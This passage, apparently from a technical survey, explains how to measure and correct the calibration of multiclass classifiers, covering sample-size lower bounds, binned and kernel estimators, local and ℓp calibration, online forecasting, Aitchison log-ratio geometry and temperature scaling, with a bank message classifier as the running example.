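Gopalan and colleagues prove that no method avoids this in general. They measure the average distance between a model's predictions and those of the nearest canonically calibrated model, where the distance between two vectors is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. In the six-case example, changing the predictions in cases 1, 3, 4 and 6 to (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) would make the model calibrated, because the true shares in those four cases average to exactly that vector. Each of the four predictions would move by only 0.10, so the average distance over all six cases is at most 0.07.

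Now take any test that accepts perfectly calibrated models, rejects models at distance α or more, and is right at least two-thirds of the time in both situations. For k options, once k is large enough, it needs at least

$$n \ge \left(\frac{c}{\alpha}\right)^{(k-1)/2}$$

cases, where c is a constant. The proof compares two imaginary models. Both choose their predictions at random from the same huge set of vectors, all well apart from each other and from the corners of the simplex. For the first model, whenever a vector such as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) comes up, the true option is drawn afresh with those probabilities, so the model is perfectly calibrated. For the second, the true option is drawn that way only once, and every later case with the same vector has the same true option. The second model is badly miscalibrated, since one option is always true where it gives a spread of probabilities.

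The data from the two models look exactly alike until some vector comes up twice. Waiting for a repeat is the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for a better-than-even chance that two share one of 365 birthdays. With a million vectors it takes about 1,200 cases. In general it takes about the square root of the number of vectors, which is why there is a 2 in the exponent.

Gopalan and colleagues describe how the required sample grows but don't give a value for c, so a bank with ten subjects can't use their result to work out how many messages to label. The result also covers the worst case, whereas real classifiers put most of their predictions near the corners and edges of the simplex, where far fewer vectors matter.

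### Two opposite biases in binned estimates

Grouping similar vectors into bins biases the estimate in two directions.

Binned error misses errors that cancel within a bin. A bin wide enough to hold all six vectors of the example would have an average prediction of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and the same average true shares, so the measured error would be zero. Kumar and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the binned error never exceeds the true error, and Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove the corresponding inequality for whole vectors in fixed bins. For any fixed set of bins and any yes-or-no forecaster whose forecasts vary continuously, Kumar and colleagues also construct data for which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

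Kumar and colleagues also measured the effect on ImageNet. They recalibrated the confidence of VGG16, an image classifier. They used 5,000 images to set the bins and another 25,000 to measure the error. With 15 bins, a common choice, the error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

Small samples push the other way. With 1,000 cases in 100 bins, each bin holds about ten. If a calibrated forecaster says 0.5 for all ten, the observed share will seldom be exactly 0.5, and the squared gap averages 0.025 by chance alone. A perfect forecaster would seem to have an error of about 0.16. Meteorologists found a correction, which subtracts the expected chance gap from each bin. If the forecast is s, and the event happened in a share ȳ of the bin's m cases, the corrected squared gap is

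$$(s - \bar{y})^2 - \frac{\bar{y}\,(1 - \bar{y})}{m - 1}$$

For a forecast of 0.5 that came true in seven of ten cases, the corrected squared gap is 0.040 − 0.023 = 0.017. If it came true in five, the result is −0.028, and negative values like this offset gaps that arise by chance in other bins. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed grows with the square root of the number of bins when this correction is used, and in proportion to the number of bins when it isn't. This greatly reduces the cases needed to check a single confidence value. For whole vectors, however, the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of options, so even the corrected estimate needs exponentially many cases. The correction also doesn't recover errors that cancel within a bin.

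The bias also differs between models, so comparing two raw estimates can mislead. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give an example with two equally common options. One model always assigns probability 1 to the true option, and another always predicts (0.5, 0.5). Both are calibrated, but with a single test case in a single bin, the measured error (half the sum of the absolute differences between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) is 0 for the first model and 0.5 for the second.

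Their remedy is to ask how large the estimate would be if the model were calibrated. The analyst resamples the model's predictions, draws an artificial true option from each, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this many times. If few of the artificial estimates are as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation. In a trial with a small network that reads handwritten digits, this test quite consistently flagged the versions with the lowest log loss as miscalibrated. A low p-value indicates that an error is probably present but doesn't measure its size.

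### Borrowing from nearby predictions

A neural network almost never gives exactly the same vector twice, so any method must assume something about how the true shares change from one vector to the next. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shows that miscalibration is detectable only if the true shares are a sufficiently smooth function of the prediction. Under such an assumption, it gives a test that is as sensitive as possible, up to constant factors, and a version that adapts when the degree of smoothness is unknown. As Kumar and colleagues point out, the data cannot confirm the assumption.

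Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, avoid bins by comparing cases in pairs. Each case has an error vector Y − f(X). For a calibrated model, the error vectors of two independent cases have no tendency to point the same way, however similar the predictions. For a miscalibrated one, cases with similar predictions tend to have similar errors. The squared kernel calibration error is

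$$\text{KCE}^2 = E\bigl[(Y - f(X))^{\top}\, k(f(X), f(X'))\, (Y' - f(X'))\bigr]$$

Here (X′, Y′) is a second, independent case, and the kernel k is a weight that shrinks as the two predictions move apart. In the general definition, k is a matrix, which lets errors on different options interact. For a rich enough kernel, the measure is zero only if the model is canonically calibrated. Averaging over all pairs of different cases gives an unbiased estimate, but 10,000 cases form about 50 million pairs. Averaging over 5,000 non-overlapping pairs also gives an unbiased estimate and requires much less computation, but the result is noisier.

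The width of the kernel matters much as the width of a bin does. For the six cases, let the weight be exp(−distance/width), where distance is the sum of the absolute differences between predictions. The kernel error is then 0.061 at a width of 0.1 and 0.026 at a width of 1, because the wider kernel lets the opposite errors of neighbouring cases cancel. Neither number means much by itself, so Widmann and colleagues turn the estimate into a p-value. They derive approximations to the p-value, as well as bounds that hold for any model but are usually loose.

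The kernel's shape also matters. For yes-or-no forecasts, *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) shows that the exponential weight used above, the Laplace kernel, gives a measure that tracks the distance to the nearest calibrated forecaster. The more familiar Gaussian kernel doesn't, because its measure can be exponentially small even when the calibration error is substantial. With many options, no kernel avoids the lower bound of Gopalan and colleagues, because the measure can be too small to distinguish from sampling noise even for a badly miscalibrated model.

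A kernel can also estimate the calibration function itself. Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko (2022), in *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator*, estimate the true shares behind a prediction as a weighted average of the outcomes of all other cases:

$$\widehat{E}[Y \mid f(x_j)] = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} k(f(x_j); f(x_i))\, y_i}{\sum_{i \neq j} k(f(x_j); f(x_i))}$$

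They then average the gap between this estimate and f(x_j). Their weight is a Dirichlet density, a smooth bump on the simplex that peaks at f(x_i). An ordinary bell curve near a corner would extend outside the simplex, where no prediction can lie, but the Dirichlet density changes shape to stay inside. The result is smooth in the model's outputs, so a developer can add it as a penalty to the training loss and compute it on small batches.

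Popordanoska and colleagues report that the error of their estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, with computing time proportional to n². The error rate has no term for the number of options, but it is consistent with the exponential lower bound because they assume that the predictions have a smooth density over the simplex. The models in the proof of that bound use a finite set of isolated vectors, so they have no density. With hundreds of options, the guarantee depends entirely on the smooth-density assumption.

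All these methods require choosing a width, and because the true error is unknown, it is hard to tell which choice gives the closest estimate. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2025) proposes comparing estimators of squared calibration error by a risk that they should minimise, much as one compares predictive models.

### Nearby inputs instead of nearby predictions

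The kernels so far pool cases that have similar predictions but may have nothing else in common. Suppose the bank's model gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) both to short messages from new customers and to long ones from businesses. If the two groups are equally large, and billing is the correct label for 40 percent of the first and 80 percent of the second, the errors cancel even among cases with the same prediction vector. The model can therefore be canonically calibrated even though its billing probability is wrong for both groups.

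In *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2026) look for errors of this kind by comparing each prediction vector with the average outcome of cases whose inputs are close in the network's internal representation, giving nearer cases more weight. They call a model locally calibrated if every prediction vector is within a tolerance ε of that average. They prove that a locally calibrated model also has a small canonical error as the sample grows. Its binned measures are then small too, apart from sampling noise, but a model with a small binned measure may not be locally calibrated.

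This requires more than calibration. As the neighbourhoods shrink, the average outcome approaches the true probabilities for that input, so only a model that outputs those probabilities can pass. The forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain would fail despite being canonically calibrated. A large local error can therefore come from missing information rather than miscalibration.

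To reduce local error, Barbera and colleagues train an extra network that learns a new representation and new logits together. Its loss includes the Jensen-Shannon distance between the predicted vector and the local average. This distance compares each of the two distributions with their midpoint, so it stays finite when one contains a zero. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 classifier, the method cut the largest local error by about 64 percent and the average local error by 36 percent, and it stayed competitive on the ordinary measures.

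### Counting rare vectors for less

One can also weaken the requirement enough to check it with a moderate sample. Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025) do this in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error* by changing how errors from different bins are combined. For each bin of vectors and each option, they multiply the gap between predicted and true share by the proportion of cases in the bin. They then raise these products to a power p, add them and take the p-th root. At p = 1, the sum is the canonical ECE. As p goes to infinity, only the largest product counts. For the six cases, each in its own bin, the error is 0.20 at p = 1, 0.07 at p = 2 and 0.025 at infinity.

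For every p above 1, they give an algorithm that recalibrates an existing model to error ε with a number of cases that doesn't grow exponentially with the options. It also leaves the model's Brier score almost unchanged or better, which earlier methods with comparable sample sizes did not guarantee. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2^{1/(p-1)}}{\varepsilon^{\,p/(p-1)}}\right)^{2}$$

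At p = ∞ the requirement is 1/ε², or 100 for an error of 0.1. At p = 2 it is 40,000, and at p = 1.1 it has 29 digits. These figures leave out constants too, but they show how fast the requirement grows as p approaches 1.

The saving comes from ignoring rare bins. At p = ∞, a bin with less than a share ε of the cases can't have an error above ε however wrong its predictions are, so at most 1/ε bins need checking. But ignoring rare bins also means that a model could be badly wrong about every case and still pass. If there are 10,000 equally common vectors, each 0.5 too high for one option and 0.5 too low for another, the error is 1 at p = 1, but 0.007 at p = 2 and 0.00005 at p = ∞. This may not matter much for a bank that repeatedly sees a few standard kinds of message, but it matters more when nearly every case has its own vector.

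### A guarantee for every subset of options

Gopalan and colleagues keep the rare vectors and restrict which patterns of error count. They start from a general form:

$$\sup_{w}\, \bigl|\,E\,\langle Y - f(X),\; w(f(X)) \rangle\,\bigr|$$

The function w gives each option a weight between −1 and 1, which may depend on the prediction vector, and the supremum is the largest error that any allowed w can reveal. If every such w is allowed, the result is the canonical ECE. Even if w must change gradually with the vector, checking takes exponentially many cases.

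Projected smooth calibration restricts w further. Each option's weight may depend only on one weighted sum of the predicted probabilities, with fixed coefficients between −1 and 1, and the weight may not change faster than that sum. If the coefficients are 1 for the options in a subset and 0 for the rest, the sum is the subset's total probability, such as the chance that a picture shows an animal. If the measure is small, for every subset there is a perfectly calibrated yes-or-no forecaster whose forecasts are close to the model's totals. The forecasts for different subsets need not be consistent, so there may be no single calibrated vector that produces them all.

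For the six cases, the measure is 0.015, while the canonical ECE is 0.20. The wrong predictions lie close together and their errors point in opposite directions. Weights that change gradually are nearly the same for these predictions, so the errors mostly cancel. Those errors may still matter to someone who uses the exact vectors.

Gopalan and colleagues give an algorithm that decides whether the measure exceeds α. If the model fails, the algorithm also returns a w that exposes the error. Adjusting the predictions along that w lowers the Brier score, and repeating the check and adjustment brings the model within the tolerance. For k options, the running time and sample size are of order k^{O(1/α)}, which is polynomial in k for a fixed α but can still be very large. With 100 options, α = 0.1 and the hidden constant taken as 1, it comes to 10²⁰ steps. Limiting the check to subsets of at most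 m options reduces the sample to order m^{O(1/α)}.

Some of this computation is unavoidable. Gopalan and colleagues show that no algorithm can perform the task in time k^{O(log^0.99(1/α))}, under the standard assumption that it is hard to prove that large random systems of parity equations are far from solvable. This rules out any method whose running time is polynomial in both k and 1/α, but the bound is still far below the running time of their own algorithm. Gradual weights are essential to the result. With a sharp cut-off, such as "all cases in which the total exceeds 0.5", the task becomes as hard as a well-known intractable learning problem. This difficulty also affects decision calibration.

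### Forecasting one round at a time

Theorists also study a forecaster who gives a probability vector each round, then sees the outcome, and must end up canonically calibrated even if an adversary picks the outcomes. The forecaster has to randomise, since an adversary could defeat any deterministic rule. Theorists ask how many rounds the forecaster needs to bring the average error, measured as in the canonical ECE, down to ε or less.

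The classical method spreads a grid over the simplex and needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of options d. Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, disproved a conjecture that this exponential dependence was unavoidable. Peng's method keeps about log(d)/ε² sub-forecasters, each of which predicts the average outcome over a recent window of a different length, and picks one at random each day.

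A window average predicts badly only if the stretches of time within the window differ. Each stretch then has less varied outcomes than the whole window, so its entropy, a measure of that variety, is lower. Entropy starts at no more than log d and can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of window lengths can give bad predictions, and a length chosen at random usually isn't one of them.

*High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same bound with an analysis that also covers other ways of measuring the error. *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, October 2026) improved the bound. Its forecaster stores weighted averages of past outcomes. Older outcomes count less, with weights in the proportions 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, and the forecaster uses the same weights to choose among the stored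 averages. The last two columns below take ε = 0.25, set hidden constants to 1 and drop logarithmic factors in the exponent, so they only indicate scale.

| Method | Rounds that suffice | 10 options | 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | (1/ε)^{O(d)} | 10⁶ | 10⁶⁰² |
| Peng; Fishelson and colleagues | d^{Õ(1/ε²)} | 10¹⁶ | 10⁴⁸ |
| Fishelson and Mohri | d^{O(1/ε)} | 10⁴ | 10¹² |

High accuracy still requires many rounds. Peng proved that at least d^{Ω̃(log(1/ε))} rounds are necessary, so no method can achieve a number of rounds polynomial in both d and 1/ε. Fishelson and colleagues strengthened this result by showing that, when there are enough options, the number of rounds must grow exponentially in some power of 1/ε.

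These results are consistent with the exponential bound for checking a given model, because an online forecaster chooses its own vectors and can return to the same ones until the outcomes match. It can also do this without looking at the cases, since both procedures use only averages of past outcomes. A bank checking its existing model has to work with whatever vectors that model produces.

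## Log-ratios as a geometry for probability vectors

Any method that pools similar predictions, whether with bins or a kernel, needs a rule for measuring the distance between two prediction vectors. The difference between 0.01 and 0.001 is much smaller than the difference between 0.50 and 0.59, but 0.01 is ten times 0.001, while 0.59 is only 1.18 times 0.50. The statistician John Aitchison built a geometry on ratios and presented it to the Royal Statistical Society in January 1982 (Greenacre, Grunsky and colleagues, 2022).

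Aitchison studied compositional data, meaning lists of the parts of a whole, such as the minerals in a rock. A bigger sample of the same rock contains bigger amounts in the same ratios, so Aitchison treated only the ratios as information. The lists (6, 3, 1), (60, 30, 10) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) are therefore the same composition. Dividing a list by its total gives the version that sums to 1. Statisticians call this step closure and write it C.

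### Adding and stretching

Aitchison's geometry has its own versions of addition and multiplication. Perturbation multiplies two vectors part by part and rescales the result. Powering raises every part to the same power α and rescales. For K options,

$$x \oplus y = C(x_1 y_1, \dots, x_K y_K), \qquad \alpha \odot x = C(x_1^{\alpha}, \dots, x_K^{\alpha})$$

Logarithms turn perturbation into addition of log-ratios, and powering by α into multiplication of every log-ratio by α. Powering (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) by 2 changes the ratios from 6 : 3 : 1 to 36 : 9 : 1 and gives (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). Temperature scaling with T = 2 is powering by one half, and turns the same vector into (0.47, 0.33, 0.19). The centre of the simplex, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), acts as zero because perturbing by it changes nothing.

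The Aitchison distance compares the log-ratio of every pair of options in one vector with the same log-ratio in the other:

$$d_A(x, y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Bigl(\log\frac{x_i / x_j}{y_i / y_j}\Bigr)^2}$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the two log-ratios. By this measure, the point (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is 1.28 from the centre. The corners of the simplex are infinitely far from every point inside it.

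### Three sets of coordinates

A K-option vector has K(K − 1)/2 pairwise log-ratios, but K − 1 numbers are enough to recover them all. Additive log-ratios (alr) compare each option with one reference option. Centred log-ratios (clr) compare each option with the geometric mean g(p) of all K, and always sum to zero:

$$\text{alr}_i(p) = \log\frac{p_i}{p_K}, \qquad \text{clr}_i(p) = \log\frac{p_i}{g(p)}$$

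Egozcue, Pawlowsky-Glahn and Mateu-Figueras (2003), in *Isometric Logratio Transformations for Compositional Data Analysis*, introduced a third set, the isometric log-ratios (ilr). One common version compares the second option with the first, then the third with the first two, and so on:

$$\text{ilr}_i(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{i(i+1)}}\log\frac{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_i}{(p_{i+1})^i}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, K-1$$

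For the bank's vector (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with fraud as the last option, the three sets are as follows.

| Coordinates | Values | Straight-line length |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, fraud as reference | (1.79, 1.10) | 2.10 |
| Centred | (0.83, 0.14, −0.96) | 1.28 |
| Isometric | (0.49, 1.18) | 1.28 |

Straight-line distances in the centred and isometric coordinates equal Aitchison distances. In additive coordinates, they depend on the choice of reference. With password as the reference, the length falls from 2.10 to 1.30. The Freie Universität Berlin's statistics course therefore warns against measuring distances or angles in additive coordinates.

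A softmax classifier already works in these coordinates. The logits behind (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) were 1.79, 1.10 and 0, and the first two are the additive log-ratios in the table. Subtracting the logits' mean, 0.96, gives the centred ones. Yamada, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove this in general in *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex*, and note that its ingredients were well known.

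All isometric coordinate systems are rotations or reflections of one another, so the choice among them often doesn't affect results. Yamada and colleagues tried three sets of centred or isometric coordinates on microbiome and single-cell data. Support vector machines and logistic regression each had the same accuracy with all three sets. The accuracy of random forests, which depend on the choice of axes, differed only modestly.

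The choice does affect how easily a person can interpret the coordinates. Yamada and colleagues fit theirs to a tree of options, so one coordinate might compare the geometric mean of the animal probabilities with that of the vehicle probabilities. If cat and dog are the only animals, a model that gives them 0.49 and 0.01 and a model that gives them 0.25 each agree that the chance of an animal is 0.50, but the geometric means are 0.07 and 0.25. Erb and Ay (2020) point out in *The Information-Geometric Perspective of Compositional Data Analysis* that a geometric mean of probabilities has no straightforward interpretation as a probability. Finding the chance of an animal still requires adding the probabilities of cat and dog.

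### Bayes' rule as addition

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each option after some evidence. It multiplies the option's earlier probability, the prior, by its likelihood, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the option is true, and then rescales. That is a perturbation. Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, write it for a prior π, likelihoods w and result P as

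$$P = w \oplus \pi, \qquad \text{ilr}(P) = \text{ilr}(w) + \text{ilr}(\pi)$$

Suppose the bank's prior is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for billing questions, password problems and fraud reports, and the word "unauthorised" appears in 1 percent, 1 percent and 12 percent of them respectively. Multiplying the prior by these rates gives 0.006, 0.003 and 0.012, which rescale to (0.29, 0.14, 0.57). The log-ratio of fraud to billing starts at log(0.1/0.6) = −1.79, and the word adds log 12 = 2.48. The result is 0.69, or odds of two to one in favour of fraud.

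The word moves every prior by the same vector, of Aitchison length 2.03, but the resulting change in probability depends on the prior. Here the probability of fraud rises from 10 to 57 percent, while from a prior of 0.1 percent it would rise only to 1.2 percent. A second clue adds its own vector if the two clues are independent within each type of message.

I. J. Good and Alan Turing used this additivity for two options in the 1940s, under the name "weight of evidence". The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that it does not extend to more than two hypotheses. Noé and colleagues agree with him only about log-ratios taken one at a time, because the log-ratios do add when taken together as a vector.

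### Calibrated likelihood functions

The total of a likelihood vector means nothing: (0.01, 0.01, 0.12) and (1, 1, 12) are the same evidence. Aitchison's premise therefore holds exactly for likelihoods, and Noé and colleagues define calibration for them directly. Take all cases in which the model reports a particular likelihood vector l (in isometric coordinates), and let f_i(l) be how often that report occurs among cases whose true option is i. The model is calibrated if, for every l it reports,

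$$\text{ilr}\bigl(f_1(l), \dots, f_K(l)\bigr) = l$$

or, in their words, "the likelihood function of the likelihood function is the likelihood function". Suppose the model reports that its evidence is twelve times as likely under fraud as under billing. If that report occurs for 6 percent of fraud messages and 0.5 percent of billing messages, the factor of twelve is right. If it occurs for 2 percent of billing messages, the evidence is worth only a factor of three.

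With the correct prior, calibration of the likelihoods is equivalent to canonical calibration, since the same prior vector appears on both sides and cancels. The two differ when the shares of the options change. Suppose fraud becomes three times as common relative to the other subjects, while the wording of messages on each subject stays the same. Messages whose correct probabilities were (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) now have correct probabilities of (0.50, 0.25, 0.25), so the old probabilities are no longer calibrated. The likelihoods are still calibrated, and the bank only has to add a new prior.

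The definition also restricts how calibrated evidence can be distributed. With two options, let l now be the log-likelihood-ratio of the first against the second, so that calibration requires f₂(l) = e^(−l) f₁(l). If l has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² when the first option is true, the right-hand side integrates to exp(σ²/2 − μ). A probability density must integrate to 1, so

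$$\sigma^2 = 2\mu$$

If an overconfident model multiplies every log-likelihood-ratio by T, the mean goes from μ to Tμ and the variance from 2μ to 2T²μ, which is 2T times the new mean. A mean of 4 with a variance of 16 therefore suggests T = 2. This estimate requires no binning, but it works only if the calibrated log-ratios are normal and the prior has been subtracted first. For more than two options, Noé and colleagues prove that normal likelihood vectors have the same covariance matrix under every option, and that this matrix determines all the means.

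They used this theorem to build a classifier, in which an invertible neural network maps each input to a likelihood vector with the required distributions. On handwritten digits, it was right 94.4 percent of the time, with a log loss of 0.22. Quadratic discriminant analysis, a classical method that fits a normal distribution to each class, was right 96.2 percent of the time but had a worse log loss of 0.86. This comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of the geometry, because the neural network is also a far more flexible model of the data. On simulated data that did follow normal distributions, the classical method had the smaller calibration loss, 0.011 bits compared with 0.038 for the network.

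### Overconfidence as overlong log-ratios

Let r be the true shares among the cases that receive the prediction p. A model is overconfident in every direction if

$$\text{clr}(p) = T\,\text{clr}(r), \qquad T > 1$$

If r is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and T is 2, the model predicts (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). Its confidence is 18 percentage points too high, and it assigns fraud a probability of 2 percent instead of 10 percent.

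A model can also be overconfident in only one direction. Suppose it predicts (0.66, 0.33, 0.01) for the same true shares. The ratio of billing to password is correct at 2 : 1, but the ratio of billing to fraud is 66 : 1 instead of 6 : 1. Confidence is only six percentage points too high, but the model understates fraud tenfold. Dividing all log-ratios by the same number would shrink the correct ratio along with the wrong one, so fixing this requires a recalibration map that treats directions differently.

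A model's confidence in its top option can be exactly right even when its other probabilities are wrong. If the true shares are (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and the model predicts (0.50, 0.499, 0.001), the top option is correct half the time, matching the model's confidence, but the third option occurs ten times as often as predicted.

A prediction can be wrong even when its length is right. When the bank's model predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the true shares are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), both vectors are 1.28 from the centre. In centred coordinates they differ by (0, 1.10, −1.10). This difference is at right angles to the direction that favours billing over the other two options equally. The model is as certain as the true shares justify, but it swaps the probabilities of the other two options.

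All of these comparisons need the true shares, so an analyst has to average the outcomes before taking logarithms, because a single outcome such as (1, 0, 0) is a corner, where the log-ratios aren't finite. The order matters for predictions too. Suppose a calibrated model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 in half the cases and 0.5 in the other half. "Yes" is then true 70 percent of the time, but averaging the log-ratios gives odds of 3 : 1, or 75 percent. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues, 2024) uses a log-ratio average as the baseline from which each input feature's contribution moves the prediction. This average suits an explanation whose parts must add up, but it doesn't estimate how often each option occurs.

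### One pair of moves, several distances

Moving from the probability vector a = (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) to b = (0.50, 0.499, 0.001) makes the third option ten times less likely. Moving from a to c = (0.59, 0.40, 0.01) shifts nine percentage points from the second option to the first.

Two rivals to the Aitchison distance are useful here. The Fisher–Rao distance takes the square root of every probability, which places the vectors on a sphere, and measures the arc between them:

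$$d_F(x, y) = 2\arccos\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sqrt{x_i y_i}\Bigr)$$

The Hilbert distance is the largest change in any pairwise log-ratio:

$$d_H(x, y) = \max_i \log\frac{x_i}{y_i} - \min_i \log\frac{x_i}{y_i}$$

| Distance | a to b | a to c |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.013 | 0.127 |
| Fisher–Rao | 0.137 | 0.182 |
| Aitchison | 1.89 | 0.26 |
| Hilbert | 2.32 | 0.37 |

The rows use different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The second move is ten times as long as the first by Euclidean distance but about a seventh as long by Aitchison distance.

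The losses determine which move matters. Suppose every wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.45. At a and b, choosing the first option has an expected loss of 0.50, so the model should abstain. At c the expected loss is 0.41, so the model should answer, which means only the second move changes the decision.

Now suppose the third option is a rare disaster, and missing it incurs a loss of 100, while missing the second option or abstaining incurs a loss of 1. Answering has an expected loss of 1.49 at a, 0.60 at b and 1.40 at c, so this time only the move from a to b changes the decision, from abstaining to answering.

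The Aitchison distance ranks the moves correctly for the disaster, but partly by luck. Expected loss is a weighted sum of probabilities, so the arithmetic difference of 0.009, multiplied by the 99 units of extra loss, changed the decision. If the third probability had fallen from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹, the Aitchison distance would still have been about 1.88, but the expected loss would have changed by less than a millionth. A user who knows the losses can compute the effect on the decision without any of these distances.

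Fisher–Rao distance instead measures how easily data can distinguish two probability vectors. For nearby vectors, the number of labelled cases needed to tell them apart is roughly proportional to one over the squared distance. Telling a from b therefore takes about 1.8 times as many cases as telling a from c, although a and b are much farther apart in log-ratios.

### Is this the right geometry?

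More than one distance respects the invariances of compositional data. Faugeras (2024), in *An invitation to intrinsic compositional data analysis using projective geometry*, shows that the Hilbert distance, like Aitchison's, ignores the total, treats all options alike, stays the same when both vectors undergo the same perturbation, and never grows when an option is removed. Yamada and colleagues write that Aitchison geometry is "not a modeling choice" but the only structure that respects these invariances, which is too strong as a claim about distances. To single out Aitchison's distance, we must also require that distances come from an inner product, as they do in Euclidean space. That requirement is convenient for regression but not necessary for abstaining or deferring.

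Many statisticians also doubt the premise that only ratios matter. Greenacre and Erb (2026), in *The statistical analysis of complete compositional data*, argue that the original scale gives a simpler and often more valid interpretation when a composition is complete. One of their examples is how people spend the 24 hours of a day. *Analysis of composition on the original scale of measurement* (2023) recommends fitting a model to the application rather than transforming the data. A prediction vector over an exhaustive list of options is also complete. Its total is meaningful, and a 1 percent chance of fraud means the same thing whatever the other options are. The argument for ratios is much stronger for likelihoods than for posterior probabilities.

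Ruling out an option leaves the log-ratios among the others unchanged. If a clerk rules out fraud, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.67, 0.33), and billing is still twice as likely as password. This is Bayes' rule again, with "not fraud" as the evidence. Taking the fraud label off the list can change the ratios, because fraud reports would still arrive and need another label. If they all counted as billing, the true shares would be 0.7 and 0.3. Agents with changing option lists also face this problem.

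Compositional statisticians usually want a distance that does not grow when an option is removed, but Fisher–Rao distance can. Between (0.01, 0.09, 0.90) and (0.09, 0.01, 0.90) it is 0.57. Removing the third option and rescaling gives (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), which raises the Fisher–Rao distance to 1.85, while the Aitchison distance stays at 3.11. The rise is reasonable for decisions, because the two forecasts agreed about the option that was 90 percent likely and disagreed about the two that remain.

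The Fisher–Rao distance has the advantage when an option is split. If the bank divides fraud into card fraud and transfer fraud, each with half of the probability, its uncertainty over the original three subjects does not change. Yet the Aitchison distance from a to b rises from 1.89 to 2.31, because the tenfold change now counts for two options, while the Fisher–Rao distance stays at 0.137. Erb and Ay cite the general theorem that the Fisher metric, which underlies the Fisher–Rao distance, is the only metric that stays invariant when outcomes are grouped more coarsely without losing information. They also prove that merging options never increases the Aitchison distance, which is a weaker property.

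Canonical calibration does not depend on whether predictions are expressed as probabilities or log-ratios. Each prediction vector has exactly one set of log-ratios, so grouping cases by either produces the same groups. The geometry matters only when an analyst pools unequal vectors. Equal-width bins on probabilities would usually put a and b together, while equal-width bins on log-ratios might separate them and pool a with c.

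### Zeros and very small probabilities

A log-ratio with a zero in it is infinite, and so are the Aitchison and Hilbert distances computed from it. Noé and colleagues think probabilities of zero should not occur anyway. A prior of zero stays zero whatever the evidence, so the statistician Dennis Lindley's "Cromwell's rule" forbids it. Someone who has proved an option false should take it off the list instead of giving it a probability of zero.

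Many zeros come from how an analyst reads a language model's probabilities, for example by counting answers over twenty runs, or from a model writing "0%" in place of a small probability. Coenders and colleagues, reviewing Aitchison's 1982 article, stress his point that how a zero is treated must depend on why it occurred.

The usual repair for zero counts is to add a small number, called a pseudocount, to every option's count. Yamada and colleagues do this, with a different pseudocount for each dataset. The choice of pseudocount can affect the result more than the data do. Suppose twenty runs give counts of 12, 8 and 0. Adding 0.5 to each count makes the third probability 0.023, while adding 0.01 makes it 0.0005. The two resulting probability vectors are 3.15 apart in Aitchison distance, more than twice the distance from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to the uniform distribution.

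Small nonzero probabilities cause a milder form of the same problem. An option with a true share of 0.001 has a 37 percent chance of never occurring in 1,000 labelled cases, a 37 percent chance of occurring once, and a 26 percent chance of occurring more often. Its estimated log-ratio is therefore infinite more than a third of the time. With hundreds of options, most of the Aitchison distance between the prediction and the outcome frequencies can come from this sampling noise.

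Greenacre and colleagues recommend giving up a little of the theory. They argue that results need to be only nearly the same after the removal of an option, not exactly the same, and this lets an analyst replace the logarithm with a power transformation:

$$\frac{p^{\beta} - 1}{\beta}$$

As β approaches zero, this becomes log p. With β = 1/2, probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0 become −1.80, −1.94 and −2, whereas the logarithm would give −4.61, −6.91 and minus infinity. However, evidence no longer adds exactly when β is not zero.

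## Correcting overconfidence in log-ratio coordinates

An overconfident model has log-ratios that are too long, and the simplest repair is to divide them all by the same number. This is temperature scaling. An analyst fits a temperature T on held-out labelled cases, and each predicted probability p_k becomes

$$q_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{p_1^{1/T} + \dots + p_K^{1/T}}$$

With a temperature of T = 2, the vector (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) becomes (0.59, 0.26, 0.15). The ratio of the first option to the third falls from 16:1 to 4:1. Temperatures above 1 lower the confidence and temperatures below 1 raise it, but neither changes the top option.

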